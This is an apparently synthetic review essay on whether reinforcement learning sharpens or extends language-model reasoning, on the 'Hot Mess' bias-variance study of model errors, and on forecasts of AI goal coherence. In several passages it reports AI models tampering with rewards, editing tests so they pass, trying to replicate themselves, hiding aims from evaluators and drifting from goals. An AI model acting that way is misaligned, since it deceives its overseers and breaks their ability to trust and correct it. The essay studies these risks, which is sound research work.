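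The researchers themselves also trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Trained problems, 1 try | Trained problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
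| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, the gap between the model's accuracy with one try and with 256 tries shrank from 58.9 points to 35.6, so its results became much steadier though its size stayed fixed. One-try accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps and hardly at all in the last 150, when more than half of the drop in 256-try accuracy occurred.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find but teaches it no new ones. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a group of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model did not. The base model's successes were not mostly lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics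 problems it had solved and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

Some of their results suggest that the training method matters. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 raised pass@128, though the base model still scored higher. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not recover the problems it could no longer solve, so reduced randomness was not the only cause. A model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Distillation can therefore add abilities that this kind of reinforcement learning did not, which is another reason not to treat a small distilled model as evidence about the effect of size.

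### Can better sampling replace the training?

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it directly should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, which they set to 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Lowering the temperature applies the same power to one token at a time, which can favor different answers. Suppose a model can write "ab" with probability 0.4, "ba" with probability 0.3 and "bb" with probability 0.3. Raising these to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so power sampling writes "ab" 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling first applies the power to the first token, where "b" has a total probability of 0.6, so it starts with "b" 84% of the time even though "ab" is the most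 probable complete answer.

Calculating the power distribution exactly would require listing every possible answer. Karan and Du instead start with a draft, pick a random point in it, and have the model rewrite everything after that point. They use a formula based on the probabilities of the two versions to choose which one to keep, then repeat the process. The next table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on one try.

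| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone recovered about two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and power sampling recovered 87%. Power sampling also kept the base model's pass@k at large k. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC (2026)* describes a faster version that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. On these tasks, much of a base model's inconsistency seems to come from the sampling method, so a comparison of base and trained models should test more than one.

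The result did not hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, and its accuracy on one try at 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling was no better than always picking the base model's most probable token. The sampler may have caused part of the failure, since the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

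Their main experiment tested where in a solution the gain arose. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the software inserted the trained model's choice. These insertions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. When the base model kept the same opening word but used its own most probable token at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Training had therefore changed which token the model favored at a few important points, which sharpening cannot do. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so accuracy can improve without losing as much variety.

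The trained model began nearly every solution with "Alright, I have this problem", and sets of 16 solutions averaged 3.2 distinct openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The word may lead the model to imitate writers in the pretraining text who talk through a problem and check their work, though the researchers did not test this. If so, outcome rewards would concentrate the model on a persona, though one that nobody chose. Prompting the base model to write as several different careful problem-solvers would help test this, because the persona explanation predicts that many of them should do well.

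### Training that reaches new problems

Other researchers have found clear cases in which training extends what a model can do. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, and wrote new puzzles for it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters tried each of the 100 test puzzles in one family 128 times and solved none. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

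Pass-or-fail rewards alone failed because every group of attempts scored 0. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%. They tested whether skills transfer on a different set of tasks, which ask for programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygons. On these tasks, training carried over to harder versions of the same task and to combinations of separately learned skills, but the models did poorly on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

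Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning then had two effects:

- On problems of 2 to 10 steps, it raised pass@1 but not pass@128.
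- On longer problems, it raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the pretraining range.

Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble the first case because pretraining text covers them well, while the invented puzzles are closer to the second. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite (2025)* reports that reinforcement learning built new combinations of skills only when the model already had the component skills.

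In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 tries, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, so outcome rewards cannot account for the whole gain.

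In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model initially produced a target behavior about 0.5% of the time. Rewards for partial progress raised that to nearly 50% without a teacher model, while pass-or-fail rewards did not work.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sharpening. A model can produce any text with some tiny probability, so any gain could count as sharpening if the number of tries were unlimited. A practical test is whether the base model could find the solution in an affordable number of tries. By that standard, Sun and colleagues' model gained a new ability.

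### Where the dispute stands

The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports Yue and colleagues on ordinary mathematics and science problems. *What Broke & Why (2026)* describes a small replication on Qwen3-14B in which training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning? (2026)* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper also found that much of the early gain came from better answer formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

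The largest of these comparisons is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who tested 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters against their starting points. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is answering before the limit on tokens runs out.
- *Reliability* is being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse.

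On physics problems, at the token limit used in training, the average gain was about 4.6 points, of which 2.6 came from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only five still showed a real difference after more samples and closer reading.

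He then examined why trained models were right more often on problems that their starting models could also solve. In a random sample, language models acting as readers identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a wrong solution but had not carried it through. The training made the model more consistent at using steps it could already produce. The result applies to models that could already reason at length, since all 20 starting models had been through distillation or other post-training.

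Researchers who favor longer training point to ProRL, which Sun and colleagues cite as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities on unfamiliar puzzles. Yang's sample includes its successor, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps. On physics, its entire gain at the training token limit came from finishing answers before the tokens ran out. However, it produced two of the five real new solutions, and its reach would rise to 6.7 points if problems counted as unsolved whenever the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens on them. Across the 16 models with published training lengths, longer training did not predict more reach. Yang leaves open whether reach grows with model size.

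*Ring-Zero (2026)* applied outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to two much larger base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. In a test with 1,024 tries per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on a single try kept climbing. Training at first expanded the set of problems the model could solve, then made it solve those problems more consistently. Neither side had described this pattern.

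The larger model also did better under the same training, reaching 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200. This fits the idea that size and outcome training work together, but the gap includes any advantage the larger model had before this training. When the researchers trained the smaller model on solutions from a model that had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning, presumably the larger one, its score rose to 86.2%. The smaller model was therefore large enough to use the better methods, although reinforcement learning alone had not led it to them.

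These studies all agree that outcome rewards can make a model succeed more consistently at a fixed parameter count, but they differ on how often the training also adds something new.

### Steadier answers and steadier goals

A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so rewarding correct answers pushes every attempt toward the same result. A stable goal is harder to specify, because the agent must keep pursuing the same outcome when the task, setting or available methods change, and a reward for passing tests does not define what it should pursue in other settings.

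*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether outcome rewards make models more goal-directed. It compares models trained directly on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained by RLHF. Its benchmark looks for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or copies of themselves. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to replicate itself.

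The comparison cannot show that outcome rewards caused such behavior, because the released models differ in more than the training method. They come from different generations, with different pretraining data and probably different sizes. Models trained on outcomes have usually also gone through preference optimization, as GLM-4.5 did. They also reason at length before acting, which gives an evaluator more text to search for a suspicious plan. Two models that would act the same way may look very different on such a test if only one of them writes "I could copy myself".

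Training a model and watching its behavior change is better evidence. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four environments with built-in loopholes. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows that reward can produce a steady pattern of behavior that nobody requested. It does not show that outcome rewards do this more than RLHF, which also rewards whatever pleases an imperfect judge.

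A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a loophole can take over. Suppose a coding model solves a task honestly in 98% of its attempts and edits the tests in the other 2%. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time and edited tests pass 90% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the weight of a strategy by its success rate, then

new odds of editing = old odds × 0.9 / 0.3,

so the odds triple every round. The share of attempts that edit the tests rises from 2% to 62% after four rounds and 94% after six. The calculation has the same form as the persona formula in the previous section, except that the training selects a strategy instead of a character. The model's behavior is more uniform after six rounds than after four, but its conduct has moved away from what the developers wanted.

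Even if a model follows a completely uniform strategy, its goal remains uncertain. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several simple motivations that reward training might produce. A model might want a high reward on the current task, strong reinforcement of each individual action, or continued deployment regardless of reward. Models with these different motivations could behave identically during training and differently afterwards. For example, a model that wants reward might stop trying once it knows that nobody is scoring its work, while one that wants to stay deployed might keep trying as long as a user could complain. Measuring how steady a model's answers are cannot show which of these motivations it has.

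Tests that follow an agent over time come closer to measuring goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. This definition separates competence from faithfulness to the objective, which accuracy scores combine. An agent can solve each small task reliably while gradually abandoning the objective those tasks were meant to serve, or it can stay faithful to an objective it pursues badly.

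A controlled comparison would measure drift in versions of one base model that differ only in their post-training. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints include much of what this comparison needs, because one branch received only reinforcement learning and another went through instruction tuning and preference optimization first. The branch with only reinforcement learning would have to follow an assigned goal well enough for its drift to be meaningful. One reason to run the test is that Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during the outcome-based stage. Training that made the model better at checkable tasks apparently also made its opinions depend more on who was asking.

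## Errors of reasoning models at different sizes

A model rewarded for correct results can succeed more consistently, but it still fails on some tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship program at Anthropic, examined whether models fail in the same way each time. A model that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, while a model with no stable goal should make different ones. The study measured how the consistency of mistakes changes as models grow and as they reason for longer.

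### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose a model attempts one task many times. Its bias is the distance between its average result and the right one, and its variance is how widely the results spread around their average. With squared distances,

error = bias² + variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A value of 1 means its average result is right and all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

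On a pass-or-fail check, such as an automatic test of code, a pass can count as 1 and a failure as 0. If p is the chance of passing, then bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the error is their sum, 1 − p. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so on a single test it equals p, the pass rate.

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
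| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

A model that improves from 20% to 80% makes a quarter as many errors, but its error-incoherence quadruples.

Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is total variance divided by total error, which equals the probability that a second attempt passes when the first has failed. It can therefore rise or fall as a model improves. The invented model from earlier solved each of ten problems 30% of the time before training. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three. Its error falls from 0.70 to 0.37, and its error-incoherence falls from 30% to 17% because most of its remaining failures are on those three problems.

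### Models, tasks and samples

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all current in the summer of 2025. They used two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which a model edits code and runs commands. They also asked safety questions from Perez and colleagues' collection, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

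They drew at least 30 samples for each question. On the multiple-choice tests, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers for each set, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness in sampling.

Hägele and colleagues also asked the commercial models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. The format can change the score considerably. Suppose a model is torn between the right option and one wrong option. If it has to choose, it picks each half of the time, which gives a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 when the squared errors are summed over the options. If it instead gives both options 50% every time, the bias² is still 0.5 but the variance is 0, so the score falls from 50% to 0%. They found similar trends in both formats, and when they replaced squared distances with KL divergence,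 the measure of difference between probability distributions that they use for their main results.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

When the researchers sorted questions by how much reasoning they took, errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning, for every model and type of task. On the software problems, incoherence rose with the number of actions. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

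Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half controls for this. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. But raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

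A critic on LessWrong argued that the split does not settle whether length causes the disagreement, because some questions may allow more answers after a long argument than after a short one. For example, every short, plausible argument about a chemistry question might lead to option B, while longer arguments could lead to A, C or D. Longer attempts would then disagree more because of the question, whichever model answered it. The objection is fair, but the correlation between length and disagreement remains.

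According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, a developer can stop Qwen3's reasoning at a chosen length and insert an instruction to answer immediately. Researchers could use this to cut the same 30 attempts at several lengths and compare the answers. That would separate the effect of length from whatever makes some attempts run longer than others.

### Size on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions into groups by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Bias fell as the models got larger, at about the same rate in all groups. Variance fell quickly on the questions that needed the least reasoning and much more slowly on those that needed the most. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

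| Model and questions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy or hard questions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Large model, easy questions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 33% |
| Large model, hard questions | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 60% |

The large model does better on both easy and hard questions, but its errors are more consistent than the small model's on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones.

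Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU. In Llama 3, error-incoherence did not rise with size even on the hardest group. In Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Error-incoherence rises only slightly with model size on hard questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM (2026), examines the paper's size results. In Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. RobertM thought the rises in Qwen3 looked like noise. The post at first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but RobertM weakened that claim after a commenter objected. These results suggest that larger language models make more consistent errors on easy questions, with no reliable gain in consistency on hard ones.

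Even the gain on easy questions may be partly an artifact. Hägele and colleagues assume that every answer key is correct. If a few keys are wrong, a strong model will give the true answer each time and be scored as consistently mistaken. As larger models make fewer real mistakes, these cases make up a larger share of their measured errors, so error-incoherence would fall with size even if the remaining real mistakes were as random as before.

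Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to RobertM that greater intelligence was clearly associated with more error-incoherence in two of three settings. Neither of those two settings tested large language models. One is an experiment with very small networks, described below. The other is a survey Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, in which volunteers listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The raters judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. These rankings reflect people's impressions, and the survey defined coherence as how well an entity's behavior fits a single set of goals, which is different from the share of error due to variance.

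### What else differed between the Qwen3 models

The Qwen3 comparison cannot show whether coherence comes from size or from post-training, because every model in it had been post-trained, and the amount and kind of post-training changed with size. Among the ordinary Qwen3 models, only the 32-billion-parameter version went through Alibaba's full post-training, which included outcome-based reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. Those with 14 billion parameters or fewer are all distilled models.

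Alibaba distilled the smaller models in two phases, using either the 32-billion-parameter model or a 235-billion-parameter one as the teacher. Each smaller model first trained on answers the teacher had generated, both with and without reasoning. It then generated its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

The second phase matters when measuring variance because a student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would also match its teacher's randomness, whatever the student's size. The trend across Qwen3 sizes may therefore partly reflect how closely students of different sizes copy a teacher, which is a poor guide to how models of those sizes would behave if Alibaba had trained each one separately.

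Hägele and colleagues compared training stages in one respect, plotting accuracy against size for Qwen3 models in three conditions: base, instruction-tuned, and with reasoning turned on. Accuracy rose more steeply with size when reasoning was on, and they suggest that reinforcement learning and size multiply each other's effects. The comparison is weak evidence for that because they scored the first two conditions from the probabilities of the answer options, without any written reasoning, so the steeper slope may come from letting the model reason. If they used the original Qwen3 releases, which combine both modes in one network, the instruction-tuned and reasoning models had the same parameters.

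The same plot for error-incoherence would be more useful. The researchers already scored the base models by probability, which avoids most formatting problems. Repeating each question with different worked examples before it would make it possible to measure variance. If base models became more consistent with size as quickly as their tuned versions, size would be the better explanation. A gap that appeared only after post-training would favor the other explanations, although distillation would still leave its cause unclear. The Tülu 3 models would make a cleaner comparison, since their two sizes share a post-training recipe.

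### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

One experiment in the paper does vary size alone. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch to imitate a simple optimization program. The program tries to reach the bottom of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. At every step, the program moves a distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. The experiment had three stages:

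1. The program ran from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each, and the researchers wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs.
2. Networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the next character, just as a language model learns to predict the next token.
3. Each network then ran without help from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, adding each step it predicted to its current position.

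Larger networks predicted the next character better, and the improvement followed a power law. They also ended closer to the function's minimum. But size reduced bias much faster than variance, so the larger networks had higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

The networks had no post-training and no persona, and all their training data came from one program with one goal, so a mixture of characters cannot explain the variance. The result is evidence against the idea that size alone makes errors more consistent, at least when the model must take many steps in a row.

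Two features of the design limit the comparison with language models. The networks always chose the most probable character, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. Their variance therefore describes how the outcome depends on the starting point, while the language models' variance describes how answers to the same question differ. The smaller networks also scored as more consistent partly because, once they could no longer follow the program's path, they stopped making progress and their variance leveled off.

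RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from wanting the wrong outcome, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the goals of far more capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in prediction loss have often carried over from toy systems to large models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. His argument is reasonable for prediction loss, whose trend researchers have checked across many sizes. Nobody has yet done the same for the ratio of bias to variance, and the trend in the language models was mixed.

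### Are language models optimizers?

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent errors. They describe large transformers as "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next by a rule. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each new token changes it. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose steps reliably improve some quantity. On this view, a language model acts as an optimizer only if training makes it one.

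The paper argues that, among all dynamical systems, those that optimize a fixed goal have measure zero, so a system drawn at random would almost certainly not be one of them. RobertM responded with Claude Opus 4.5's observation that systems able to write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models write it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was the point, because developers have to work to get almost any useful property.

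The premise is nearly uncontroversial when understood this way, but it does not establish which stage of training makes a model coherent. Pretraining is also training, on text by people who were mostly trying to achieve something. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters with goals. If so, a base model may already be able to act like an optimizer when it writes as such a character. Hägele and colleagues did not measure error-incoherence in base language models, and they write that they did not investigate the mechanisms behind their results.

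They do suggest one mechanism for the effect of length, which is that small random errors add up unless something corrects them. Suppose each step of a task adds an independent random error with variance s². After 100 steps without correction, the variance is 100s². If the model removes 10% of its accumulated deviation before each new error, the variance levels off at

s² / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3s².

Outcome-based reinforcement learning could plausibly teach models to correct themselves, because attempts in which a model catches its own mistakes earn more reward. Hägele and colleagues suspect that better correction explains why larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent. They looked for signs of correction by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, relative to its length. On GPQA they found no clear relationship, and on MMLU the models that wrote "Wait"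 more often on a group of questions were less consistent on those questions. The word may be a poor sign of successful correction.

Averaging several answers also reduces variance. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging eight answers cuts variance to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 80% to 33%, without changing the model's size or training. The method suits questions better than actions, since an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

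Another LessWrong post suggests that models on long tasks lose track of their original instructions as text accumulates. Repeating the instructions just before an important decision would test this. If errors then became more consistent, the earlier inconsistency would have come from how the model used information it already had, which could also happen in a model with perfectly stable goals.

### Is error-incoherence a kind of incoherence?

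RobertM mainly objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent works against itself or has no stable aim. Under the paper's definition, a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM sees no reason to find the first model's score reassuring.

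Sohl-Dickstein replied that the score would be somewhat reassuring. If such a model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and from moment to moment. He added that companies work hard to reduce total errors but do not try to change the balance between bias and variance, so that balance is still informative about the errors that remain.

Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagreed about deceptive models, which hide their aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein argued that deception would appear as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. RobertM expected such a model to look friendly during the measurement. RobertM is right about the tests in the paper. A deceptive model that answered them correctly would leave no error to divide into bias and variance. If it made only ordinary mistakes, the division would describe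 those mistakes and not its hidden aim.

The measure also differs from the coherence of preferences, which rose with ability in the chat models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make random mistakes in chemistry, or make the same mistake every time and have circular preferences. Of the tests in the paper, the safety questions come closest to measuring preferences. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample, though the researchers chose that question as one of the most variable. When they let the models answer without options, the answers generally varied more as the reasoning grew longer.

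The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote on LessWrong that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had measured something closer to the consistency of errors across samples. They did not test whether the mistakes within a single transcript fit together. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper.

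The revised blog post mostly replaces "incoherence" with "error incoherence", and a heading that said scale does not imply "supercoherence" now refers only to errors. The post now lists as a limitation that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets and therefore reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. The paper's revised abstract also adopts the new term, but it still emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. It still predicts that the failures of future systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

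## Which trend to extrapolate

When Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents, they extend a trend in current models to systems nobody has built. Most forecasts of AI danger work this way, and each assumes that some quantity will keep growing. Size, persona training and outcome rewards can each change without the others, so people who agree about today's models can reach opposite forecasts, depending on which they expect to grow.

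### Coherence as a by-product of size

If parameter count makes models coherent, developers who build larger models to make them more capable also give them stable preferences, whatever those preferences are. This is the pessimistic reading of Mazeika and colleagues' results. An optimist who accepts the premise can reply that size is easy to measure and limit, so a developer could stop growing its models before their goals became too stable to correct.

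The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that a language model is like a captive alien actress who learns her lines without sharing her character's aims, and who becomes dangerous as she grows more intelligent. A pessimist makes that comparison in a fictional dialogue to which nostalgebraist was responding. Writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, nostalgebraist answered that nobody had found evidence of the actress, and that the added ability from GPT-2 to GPT-4 seemed to go directly into predicting text. A perfect predictor would give exactly the right probability for every next token, and that task doesn't require it to want anything.

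One commenter objected that some predictions call for action. For example, someone who has to predict a password from its hash in a text could search for it by computer or pay the text's author to reveal it. Nostalgebraist replied that the model has to produce the next token at once, and that pretraining doesn't reward steering a text toward something easier to predict later.

The reply is right about pretraining, but outcome-based reinforcement learning scores a whole attempt, so it reinforces early steps that contribute to later success. This makes nostalgebraist's argument a reason to look for goal-directed behavior in reinforcement learning more than in model size.

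Later evidence supports part of the doubt. De Marez and colleagues found no significant trend with size in how often base models yielded to pressure, although larger base models favored their answers more strongly. Mahbub and colleagues elicited orderly opinions from base models, but these were the opinions of simulated groups, which a pure predictor would also need to represent. The doubt applies less well to post-trained assistants such as GPT-4o, whose choices were orderly enough that utilities fitted to them predicted 92% of new choices.

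### Coherence around a chosen character

If persona concentration causes coherence, there is no trend to extrapolate, because the next model's coherence depends on which examples its developer trains it on and how uniform they are. A larger model could be less coherent than its predecessor if the developer mixed conflicting characters into its training data.

The optimistic inference is that developers can choose which character a model consistently expresses. Minder and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding a character's comments to pretraining text, and the finished assistant made safer choices. A consistent character should also be easier to audit. A fault that appears in 20% of answers will show up in a sample of 20 about 99% of the time, but a fault that appears in one answer in a thousand will show up only about 2% of the time.

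A pessimist can accept all of this and point out that the same process can make a bad character just as stable. Betley and colleagues made models broadly malicious by training them on flawed code, and *Story Imprinting* showed an assistant absorbing traits from fictional people whom nobody had presented as role models. Mistakes may also be hard to reverse. In some of Liu and colleagues' models, no mix of further training examples restored political balance. Audits help only if the assistant has the same character in testing as it does with users, but Lu and colleagues saw assistants drift out of character in therapy-like conversations.

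So the disagreement is about how well developers can choose and check a character, and a graph of model size is irrelevant to it. Marks and colleagues expect one of their own reasons for trusting the persona account to weaken as post-training grows.

### Coherence from more and longer reward training

If outcome rewards are the cause of coherence, the trends to extrapolate are how much of this training models receive and how long their practice tasks last. Pausing growth in model size would then give little protection. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down. Their claim is about ability, and it extends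 to coherence only if reward training makes a model's goals steadier as well as its answers. The experiments on mathematics and code did not test whether it does.

Under this explanation, optimists can hope that a model pursues what it was rewarded for, so that careful rewards produce acceptable goals. Hägele and colleagues conclude from their results, less comfortingly, that if capable models seldom pursue a wrong goal consistently by accident, the goals that developers reward by mistake make up a larger share of the danger. Researchers should then give relatively more attention to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task).

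A forecaster who looks only at the longest training task could underestimate how long a model can work toward one result. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they use more computation on a task than they used on any task in training. He thinks this makes it much harder to test for dangerous abilities, because a short test no longer shows the limit of what a model can do in a long run.

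The amount of compute that reward training needs could slow this trend. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that its returns are poor, and estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match what a model gains from using 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Developers could multiply reward training quickly while it was a small share of total compute, but once it rivals pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as their whole computing budget.

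### Sohl-Dickstein's case for measured curves

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, expects future models to get better at what their developers train them to do. He infers that their remaining errors will vary more, because errors vary more on longer tasks and more capable models will take on longer tasks. He makes an exception for a model that its developers trained toward a harmful goal.

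He bases his inference on the trend with task length, and acknowledges that the trend with model size was mixed. But the length of the tasks that models can take on depends heavily on post-training, and extending the length trend assumes that this training won't also make models better at correcting their own mistakes.

Another participant in the debate argued that varied errors might be good news, because a competent system with the wrong aim should fail the same way each time. One game-playing agent, for example, learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Frequent inconsistent failures are then weak evidence that ability has not advanced further than alignment. A critic answered that variation can be deliberate, since the best strategy in some games is to randomize. Both points seem right, because varied answers to a chemistry question probably reflect confusion, while varied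 moves against an opponent may reflect skill.

### Does the source matter?

Some pessimists think the source of coherence matters little. One commenter on the Hot Mess paper wrote that coherence is closely tied to the ability to plan, act and adapt. The commenter's expectations would be the same whether it came from larger networks, the software around a model, post-training designed to produce it, or a different kind of system, because a data center full of artificial geniuses must pursue long projects coherently to be of any use. Another commenter wrote that AI companies explicitly want this kind of ability and often measure progress by it.

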